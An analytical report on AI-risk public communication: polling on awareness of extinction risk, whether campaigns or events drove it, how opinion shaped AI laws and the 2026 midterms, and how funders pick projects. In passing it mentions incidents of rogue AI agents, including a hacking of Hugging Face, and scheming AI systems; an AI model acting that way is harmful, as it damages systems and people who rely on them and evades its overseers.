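AI did affect some election races through a local issue, the building of data centers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers played a prominent part in major contests. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) finds that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it. A candidate can win these voters by promising to block a data center, without taking any position on the risk of extinction from AI.

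Awareness and salience can therefore change separately, and how much this should worry a donor depends on the donor's goal. When the Existential Risk Observatory's figure reached 24 percent, a commenter on its post argued that raising awareness was nearly done. Otto Barten had concluded from the same result that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

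Voters could also suddenly start to care much more about AI. In a conversation published by the magazine The Argument, the pollsters noted that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular long before the Supreme Court did it, but that polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until then. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

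### What happened between the surveys

The table sets the Observatory's results beside some of the events and projects that might explain them.

| Period | Rise in awareness | News and technology | Campaigns, books and films |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 5 points | First months of ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022 | FLI's open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 3 points | Chatbots spread | The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction |
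| April 2024 to December 2025 | 9 points | Suicides linked to chatbots | ControlAI's work on extinction; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | 10 points | Incidents with AI agents, including the hacking of Hugging Face | FLI's $8 million campaign; videos by paid creators; *The AI Doc* |
| After the latest survey | Not yet measured | Coxon's resignation | Team Human; "Do Not Accept" |

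Coxon's resignation, Team Human and "Do Not Accept" cannot have caused the rise, because they all came after the Observatory published its 34 percent figure. Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, and the other two came later.

Awareness also rose as fast in early 2023, when hardly any funded campaigns existed, as it did in 2026. Pew's jump of 14 points came in the same period. The simplest explanation is that millions of people tried ChatGPT or read about it, though FLI's letter also got a lot of press. Awareness can evidently rise fast without large campaigns. Even the first survey is not a clean baseline, because the Observatory ran it after ChatGPT came out.

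Barten guesses that faster progress in AI and what he calls the "rogue AI summer", with its heavy media coverage, caused the latest rise. His guess carries some weight because he heads a group that campaigns for awareness, yet he credits events. Participants in Engagious's focus groups found the Hugging Face story more convincing than warnings from executives, which fits his guess. But most of them hadn't heard the story by mid-August, so it can't have changed many minds.

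Coxon's resignation shows how much attention an event can draw without campaign funding. One post in the thread, which said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had 40 million. The day after he resigned, Coxon was on CNN, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. The next survey will probably record a further rise in public worry, and the organizers of a campaign that began in October will be tempted to take credit for it.

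Fear for jobs has grown over the same months. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62 to 75 percent. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. People who are anxious about AI may pay more attention to stories about its dangers, though fear for jobs doesn't directly make anyone name AI as a cause of extinction.

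More people also have direct experience of AI. By February 2026, 63 percent of Americans had used it and 23 percent used it regularly, according to YouGov (2026). Quinnipiac University reported the next month that use was rising while opinions got worse. Using a chatbot might make people more aware of what AI can do, or reassure them when it makes silly mistakes, so it is unclear whether use raises or lowers worry.

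### Why the series can't settle the cause

Five surveys give only four survey-to-survey changes in public worry, and there are at least six plausible causes: better AI systems, incidents, personal use, fear for jobs, news coverage and campaigns. Most of these increased over the same period. No statistical method can separate their effects with so few surveys, even if the samples were perfect.

The causes also depend on one another. Reporters on Tarbell fellowships may cover an incident, and a YouTuber whom ControlAI pays may explain it to an audience that doesn't read newspapers. If neither the incident nor the video would have changed any minds alone, an evaluator could credit either one with the whole effect.

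Differences between groups don't help much in identifying the cause either. Concern is rising fastest among young adults, which could be due to YouTube campaigns or to fear for jobs, since young people have also grown more pessimistic about those.

A single project could probably have caused only a small part of the rise. Ten percent of American adults is about 27 million people. Suppose that each of the 1.8 million views of the SciShow episode ControlAI sponsored came from a different American adult who had never connected AI with extinction, and that 40 percent of them did so from then on, the same share as changed their answers in the Observatory's first study. That would be 720,000 people, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Explaining the whole rise would take 37 such videos, each with an entirely new audience. These assumptions are generous, though they leave out viewers who told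 their friends. Campaigns together could have contributed a few points, but a survey of 300 people probably couldn't detect the effect of any single video.

### A test that could settle it

A funder can measure a campaign's effect on the public by randomly choosing places, rather than people, to receive it. News about a resignation or a rogue AI agent would still reach places with and without the campaign.

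To test whether a campaign changes public opinion, a funder could pick 40 of the about 210 US television markets, areas in which everyone receives the same local stations. It could pair markets with similar size, politics and income, then toss a coin to decide which market in each pair gets the campaign first. A separate polling firm would ask people in all 40 markets to name likely causes of extinction and the issues that matter most to their vote. It would poll them before the campaign, just after it and two months later, mixing in questions on other subjects to hide the purpose. The second group of markets could get the campaign afterward. The researchers in Texas used much the same method when they randomized the start dates of Governor Perry's advertisements.

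The surveys would have to be much larger than the Observatory's. Researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group of markets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 34 to 39 percent, and more in practice because people in the same market see the same local news. They would need about 35,000 in each group to detect a rise of one point. One point across the country is 2.7 million adults, which a donor might consider an excellent result, so a small experiment that found nothing would not prove that the campaign had failed.

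Advertising suits this design because the sponsor can choose where it runs. A video on a popular channel is available everywhere. The funder could randomize paid promotion of the video by market, but that would measure only what the promotion added. People also share the video with others in the comparison markets, which makes the campaign look less effective than it was.

FLI's campaign could have been such a test, since it began in five states. But several of those states were considering AI laws, and local debate about the laws could have raised concern without any advertisements. If FLI had chosen the five states at random from a list of ten, the other five would have provided a fair comparison, and the only extra cost would have been polling.

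No experiment of this kind can reveal what caused the rise from 7 to 34 percent, because the earlier campaigns had no control group. For events that nobody can randomize, such as a resignation, the best option is to survey people more often. If the Observatory had surveyed 300 people every week in 2026, it could have compared the week before Coxon's post with the week after, when little else would have changed. It could also have checked whether a jump came just after the Hugging Face story, the release of *The AI Doc* or neither.

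## Does public concern change AI policy?

Donors who pay to raise public concern about AI usually hope it will influence lawmakers. Political scientists have studied for decades how often public opinion changes policy on other subjects, and their best-known result is discouraging. Martin Gilens collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed changes to US national policy between 1981 and 2002. He estimated support for each among people with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page concluded that affluent Americans and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or none. Even proposals that four in five Americans favored passed only about 43 percent of the time.

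If Gilens and Page are right, a campaign that persuades ordinary voters will change the law only when richer people or organized groups want the same thing. But there are serious objections to their conclusion.

### Whose opinion counts

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the rich and the middle class agree more than 90 percent of the time and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Wlezien called the outcome of such disagreements "a coin flip", the University of Michigan's CPS Blog reported. Peter Enns argued in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation* that even when the two groups support a policy to different degrees, they usually favor the same policies most.

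In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens replied to Enns that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them. Ordinary citizens may often get their way only because affluent people happen to agree with them. Donors make the same distinction when they ask about counterfactual impact.

Enns has since made a more damaging criticism. To find out whose opinion matters, Gilens looked separately at the policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can hide the influence of poorer people. The invented figures below illustrate the problem, with equal numbers of policies in each row.

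| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Across all four rows, support among the poor seems to make no difference, because 30 percent of policies become law whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor like them. Support among the affluent seems to matter a great deal, because the share that becomes law rises with it, from 20 to 30 to 40 percent. But the same figures would appear if legislators responded equally to both groups and something else, such as business lobbying, made the policies in the first two rows 10 percentage points more likely to become law. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

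Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't support the claim that policy ignores the average voter. When he analyzed the public as a whole, both public opinion and business groups' positions predicted whether a policy passed. With interest groups at the midpoint of their scales, his results imply that the chance of adoption rises from about 11 percent for the least popular proposal to about 74 percent for the most popular. With public opinion at its midpoint, the chance rises from about 15 percent when business groups are most opposed to about 66 percent when they are most supportive. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

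These correlations don't show that a campaign could make a bill more likely to pass by raising support for it by 10 points, because the same event might worry both voters and legislators. The data also provide little evidence about billionaires. Enns notes that a family at the 90th income percentile, which Gilens calls "affluent", earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two teachers in Bakersfield, California. The investors and executives who spend money on AI politics belong to a much smaller group.

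Pollsters mostly ask about proposals already in the news, so the link between opinion and law may be weaker for obscure ones, and many decisions about AI are obscure. A voter may strongly favor safety testing without knowing which models a bill covers or how large the fines are, and lobbyists can settle those details. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable change in policy since 1945. This shows that organized campaigns can succeed, but not how many others failed.

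Politicians' own views can shift quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, with the larger increase among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent. The second survey came soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and around the time of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, but also half a year after ChatGPT's release. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences, and they expect support for regulation to jump again as AI advances.

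Legislatures also gave AI more attention. Members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191 and enacted 14. Finding out whether public concern helps turn such proposals into law requires looking at particular decisions.

### Seven decisions about AI

The grades below refer only to mass opinion. "Strong" means that the decision would probably have been different without public concern. "Moderate" means that the participants' statements or behavior suggest public concern influenced the decision, but other explanations are still plausible. "Weak" means that there is little evidence of influence beyond the fact that the concern came before the decision.

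| Decision | Pressure that best explains it | Evidence that mass opinion mattered |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit on AI safety, 2023 | Experts and company executives | Weak |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 | Companies, investors and some Democrats in Congress | Points the other way |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | An expert report, and less resistance from companies | Weak |
| US Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials, child safety groups and artists | Moderate, for nearer harms |
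| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Its sponsors and California's example | Weak |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | The California and New York laws | Weak |
| British legislators' call for binding rules, 2025 | ControlAI's private briefings | Weak |

### The extinction statement and the UK summit

In 2023, a public warning about AI was followed by government action, as donors would hope. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI risk on May 30, and eight days later the British government announced the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most advanced AI.

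Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also responded publicly to the statement. He said people would be concerned by reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking carefully at the issue.

But Sunak was already interested in AI before the statement. In April, his government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. On May 24, six days before the statement, he had discussed AI's risks, including existential ones, with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also wanted Britain, now outside the European Union, to have a leading role in AI. The statement may have made a summit easier to announce or put extinction higher on its agenda, but he might well have held one without it.

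There is also little sign that public concern pushed him. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the statement and the summit. If the statement had an effect, this was probably because of who signed it. That is good evidence for funding efforts to organize experts to speak in public, but much weaker evidence for funding efforts to reach millions of people.

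### California's veto and second attempt

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. Its supporters campaigned publicly for months, with help from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a group of Hollywood actors. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

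The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that support for the bill among Californians rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked a question that stressed the bill's costs and found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. If the wording of a question changed people's answers so much, few of them can have known the bill well. Newsom therefore had little reason to fear that voters would punish him for a veto.

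OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom argued in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He might have given these reasons because of pressure from companies or because he thought the bill was badly designed. Favorable polls weren't enough to get the bill signed, which fits the idea that support matters little when an issue is not salient.

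Newsom also asked a group of academics to advise the state. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto. The new law didn't require audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed it. Many of the largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so complying would be easier for them.

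Polls were favorable both times, so they can't explain why the first bill failed and the second passed. The expert report and the second bill's weaker requirements explain it better. The fight over SB 1047 may still have helped, because Newsom might not have commissioned the report without it. A donor judging that campaign in October 2024 would have called it a failure, but a year later it looked more like a step toward the law that passed.

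### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote is the AI industry's clearest defeat in Congress so far, since many large companies wanted relief from state rules.

Senators were less firmly opposed than the margin suggests. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the provision. When she withdrew her support, the compromise collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had championed. Once it was certain to lose, hardly any senators wanted to be on record defending it, which suggests they thought voters would dislike it.

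Blackburn said that the moratorium could let technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives. Her state, Tennessee, already had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, partly because the moratorium would have taken power from the states. Conservative broadcasters and child safety groups campaigned against it. Any of these objections could have been decisive in a closely divided Senate, and none depended on voters believing that AI could cause human extinction.

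A second attempt failed in Congress later that year, and NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the industry's allies kept pursuing the same aim without needing votes in Congress.

This case somewhat supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that politicians respond more to nearer harms. It also suggests that public concern is more effective at stopping a policy than at passing one. Campaigners against the moratorium only had to make one provision embarrassing enough for politicians to drop. To pass a safety law, they would have to hold a majority together through committees and amendments, then get the president's signature.

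### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and presented it as building on California's law and creating a common standard while the federal government did nothing. By her own account, California's law was an important influence.

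The bill also changed before the governor signed it. The version the legislature passed would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law has no such ban and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Public support may influence whether a governor signs a bill, but few voters follow the negotiations over its contents.

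Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had left that requirement out of SB 53 the year before. AI and cryptocurrency groups had spent heavily in Illinois's March primaries and often lost, Fortune (2026) reported, and legislators may have concluded that they had less to fear from the industry. But two states had already acted and given them a model to copy, which would have made the law easier to pass whatever voters thought.

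### Briefing British legislators

ControlAI asked members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures to back a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that more than 100 had done so, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

There is fairly good evidence that the briefings led legislators to sign. The legislators signed ControlAI's own statement, often after meeting its staff. Some may already have been worried, but it is unlikely that so many would have supported the same text if nobody had asked them.

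It is much less clear that the signatures have changed policy. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it still hadn't introduced a bill when the hundredth legislator signed. Many of the supporters sat in the House of Lords or in parties outside the government. They risk little by signing, while ministers have to consider how a bill would affect investment and relations with the United States.

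ControlAI could, at almost no extra cost, test whether approaching legislators changes what they do by choosing at random which of the 650 members of the House of Commons to approach first. Six months later, researchers would compare how many of those members, and how many of the rest, had asked ministers about superintelligence, mentioned it in a debate or supported an amendment. The first group should include members who declined a meeting, because those who accept are probably the most sympathetic.

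This campaign mostly bypasses mass opinion, but constituents can still help. According to Wiblin, elected representatives take personal contact from constituents very seriously. A legislator who hears the argument from an expert and then gets fifty letters about it has a reason to act and some evidence that voters would approve.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily. Two networks of super PACs provided most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First (not the polling firm of the same name) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*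 (Stan, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates' record in the primaries | 25 of 28 won, 1 lost, 2 had yet to vote | Won in 10 of 11 races |

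Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it doesn't use the money for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports both this funding and Amodei's gift. The primary records come from an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

Groups favoring AI regulation outspent groups favoring innovation in the primaries, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by then but was holding most of it back, according to WYSU (2026). It still had $31 million in July, when candidates were neither clearly winning nor clearly losing on AI alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

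The networks fought each other directly in one race, the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, more than two-fifths of their spending in all the primaries. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack on Bores may still discourage other legislators from writing AI safety laws, even if their voters would like them. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports that both sides have since spent on state contests, which are likely to produce the sponsors of the next AI laws.

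Both networks had nearly perfect records in the primaries, although they want opposite laws. Such records are easy to achieve. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spreads small sums over races that its candidates are sure to win. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. White argues that much of these groups' power comes from politicians' fear of them. Politicians can fear a group that doesn't change many votes, so a run of expensive defeats matters even to those the groups never attacked.

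The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge reported that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centers and AI products that nobody asked for. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

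Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by the safety side. A general swing against Republicans therefore explains the results better than the nickname or the candidates' views on AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) nevertheless concludes that anger about data centers helped the Democrats.

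The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls. Both findings can be true, since someone who votes mainly on prices may also call data centers a major factor, especially if they blame data centers for their electricity bill. But few people would have switched parties over an issue that only 1 percent put first.

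Local ballot contests on data centers are the only strong evidence from the midterms that public concern changed AI policy, because voters made the decision themselves. The side that opposed development won 40 of the 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or objected to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Republican and Democratic areas voted much alike, according to Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford.

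Opponents of data centers worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some people in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". Their opposition isn't evidence of concern about extinction, and residents who have just defeated a data center may lose interest if the developer moves to the next county. David Krueger, the founder of the nonprofit Evitable, goes further in a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, arguing that voters want a pause on AI itself. The September polls do show broad support for slowing down, but votes against data centers don't show support for an international treaty.

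The industry may have raised the issue's profile more effectively than its critics did. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the industry's spending made AI more visible to voters. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If politicians now think the industry's support can hurt them, they may vote for stricter rules in the next Congress, even though AI moved few votes in this election. Nobody can check this yet because the new members don't take their seats until January 2027.

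### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is the closest historical parallel to campaigns for slower AI development. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough for anyone to explain. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that autumn most of the states and cities that voted on a freeze approved it.

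Congress responded only partly. The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 the following May. The Senate voted down a freeze in October 1983, and even the House version would not have been binding. In the 1984 presidential election, Walter Mondale supported a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Large majorities had told pollsters they wanted a freeze, but most of them cared more about other issues when they chose a president.

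*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, came out three weeks after the Senate's vote. About 100 million Americans watched it. Researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found only small changes in opinion about arms policy, perhaps because most viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible. People have raised the same objection to MIRI's "Do Not Accept" film.

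The most important viewer of *The Day After* may have been Reagan. He saw the film at Camp David about six weeks before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. His diary entry is better evidence that a film affected a leader's feelings than any in the AI cases.

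But the evidence that the film changed the treaty is weak, because the treaty had other likely causes. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he was reportedly deeply affected when he learned how much a NATO exercise in November 1983 had frightened the Soviet leadership. Most importantly, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted an agreement. There is moderate evidence that the movement made Reagan keener to be seen negotiating, since he faced an election while voters and the House were calling for restraint.

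A similar case to the Camp David screening involves AI. Bruce Reed, then deputy chief of staff to President Biden, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI in 2023 and found plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October. His staff had been working on the order for months, so the film can't have been the main cause. No donor interested in AI safety had paid for the film.

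The comparison with the nuclear freeze movement fits AI well in some respects. Each danger could affect everyone, and one country can't remove it without a rival's cooperation. A general call to stop won large majorities in polls and local ballots but didn't decide national elections. The freeze also suggests how a movement can fail to win its main demand and still affect policy, by making a president want an agreement when the other side becomes ready to sign one. For AI, that would require Chinese leaders to want a deal, and American public opinion can't make them want one.

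In other respects, AI is harder to campaign against than nuclear weapons. Campaigners have no equivalent of the photographs of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the earlier nuclear movement with international treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency, though President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, before large protests began.

Nuclear weapons also differed from AI because governments owned them and voters did not use them at work. A freeze would have cost most Americans nothing and saved them some taxes. A president who agreed to halt frontier AI would face opponents that Reagan did not, because a halt would take expected profits from some of the world's largest companies, which can fund lobbyists and election campaigns. It might also delay products that many voters want.

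## How funders decide which projects to support

Funders usually have to choose between communication projects years before anyone can tell whether one affected a law, so they rely on people's judgment rather than results. Their procedures differ mainly in how many people have to support a project before it gets money.

### Coefficient Giving's investigators

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin when a staff member, the grant investigator, notices a promising person or organization. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, though some teams often skip the first:

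1. Strong interest: the investigator talks to the potential grantee and writes a short note for senior staff, who decide whether to go on.
2. Investigation: over one to three months, and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, the investigator asks about the plan, its likely problems and what the grantee would do with different amounts of money.
3. Conditional approval: the investigator's manager and senior leadership read a longer writeup and decide, often within two weeks.
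4. Formal approval: a separate funding partner makes legal checks and pays the grant.
5. Evaluation: the investigator asks for news, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant comes up for renewal.

The decision is effectively made at the third stage, since more than 99.5 percent of the grants that passed it were funded. The grantee usually takes no part in the discussion at that stage, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the investigator understands the project and argues for it.

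Coefficient sometimes invites applications as well. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, its call for work on AI governance, listed six main considerations:

- Theory of change: whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and whether the proposed activities follow from it.
- Track record: past success with similar projects, or other signs of promise.
- Strategic judgment: whether the applicant makes sensible decisions under uncertainty and explains them openly.
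- Project risks: whether the applicant can pick out the most serious dangers instead of listing every possible one.
- Cost-effectiveness: whether the budget is reasonable, counting the time the project takes from other people.
- Scale: for a first grant, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

Coefficient judged applications "holistically", without points or published weights. It decided who could submit a full proposal mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment, and warned that most applicants rejected at that stage would get no feedback. It closed the call in January 2026 to give its staff more time to look for gaps themselves, so finding projects now depends even more on its investigators.

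Someone who wants to make a film or start a podcast can still apply to the capacity-building team. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* asks for thoughtful, evidence-based discussion. Its hypothetical examples include a documentary series that presents good arguments for and against the possibility of AI systems secretly scheming against their makers, and a book about the effects of advanced AI that covers more than the bad scenarios. A balanced documentary fits this description much better than a campaign film like MIRI's "Do Not Accept".

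The questions staff ask one another are more probing than the published criteria. In *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, Levine (2019) explains that investigators set out the best argument that a grant will achieve nothing and say why it doesn't convince them. They sometimes add a rough estimate of how much the grant might reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. The organization also encourages them to make numerical predictions that someone can check later. It no longer publishes these predictions but uses them when deciding on renewals.

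Levine was wary of elaborate theories of change that require several grantees to work together in a particular way. A video that succeeds only if another group persuades its viewers to write letters might therefore have trouble getting a grant, even if the plan is sound.

In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner defends this reliance on judgment, arguing that someone who knows a field deeply can support work without easily demonstrated evidence, and more readily if few other people have to understand the case. In 2017 the organization turned this idea into a "50/40/10 rule". For example, a program officer who gave away $10 million had to persuade senior staff of the case for at least $5 million. Up to $4 million could go to grants that senior staff doubted but could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to $1 million needed only basic checks.

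When a funder trusts one well-connected person to choose projects, that person may favor friends. According to Berger, Coefficient makes investigators keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. Outsiders can't easily check whether this prevents favoritism, because they learn little about why a grant was chosen. For example, the public note on the grant to the AI Safety Communications Centre, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes the Centre's work and focus area but doesn't explain why this was a better use of the money than another project.

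### The Long-Term Future Fund's average

Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application to one lead reviewer, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers could add their own scores. The fund paid for a project if its average score exceeded a threshold. That threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, and was 2.9 when the fund described the system in 2023.

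Under this rule, one manager's low score can prevent a project from being funded. Scores of 5, 3 and 0 average 2.7, which would have met the older threshold but falls short of 2.9. This puts communication projects at a disadvantage, because people who agree about the danger of AI often disagree about whether a particular film or protest will help.

The managers also had no common basis for scoring, because the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. One might give a zero because the budget was too high, and another because the message was too alarming. An applicant who saw the average would not know which objection had lowered it.

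### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software that simulates handing out money in small steps. It calls the method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* gives the outline, and people who have taken part have described the details:

1. An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant from someone whom Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
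2. The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications and can talk to the applicants.
3. For each application, a recommender states how much good the first dollar would do, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how the value falls in between.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements in a series of meetings and revise their numbers.
5. Tallinn states in the same way how much he values giving money to each recommender to direct.
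6. The software hands out $1,000 at a time. Each time, it picks the recommender whom Tallinn would most like to have the next $1,000, and that recommender's favorite application at that point receives it.
7. Tallinn makes any final changes.

The example below uses invented numbers. Tallinn trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $100,000. The value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the amount in the fourth column.

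| Applicant | First dollar's value to Ana | First dollar's value to Ben | More money is useless beyond | Ana gives | Ben gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film about extinction | 10 | 0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Course for journalists | 3 | 4 | $100,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Think tank | 2 | 6 | $100,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

After Ana has given the film $100,000, another dollar for it is still worth 5 to her, more than the first dollar for the course or the think tank, so she gives the film her whole share. Ben thinks the film is worthless but can't stop her from funding it. He funds the think tank until another dollar there is worth only 4 to him, then divides the rest between the think tank and the course so that another dollar for either is worth 2.4 to him. The film receives half of all the money. If SFF required both recommenders to support a project, the film would get nothing.

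Ana can't get more for the film by multiplying all her numbers by ten, because the software only compares her numbers with one another, but she can change the result by arguing with Ben in the meetings.

Applicants who can use more money get more. If the film could use only $100,000, its value to Ana would fall twice as fast and it would get about $85,000. A recommender in an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, noticed this effect and advised applicants to ask for as much as they could credibly spend. The same recommender thought that applicants also gained from having a familiar story about their impact and from knowing insiders, advantages that a filmmaker from outside the movement would lack.

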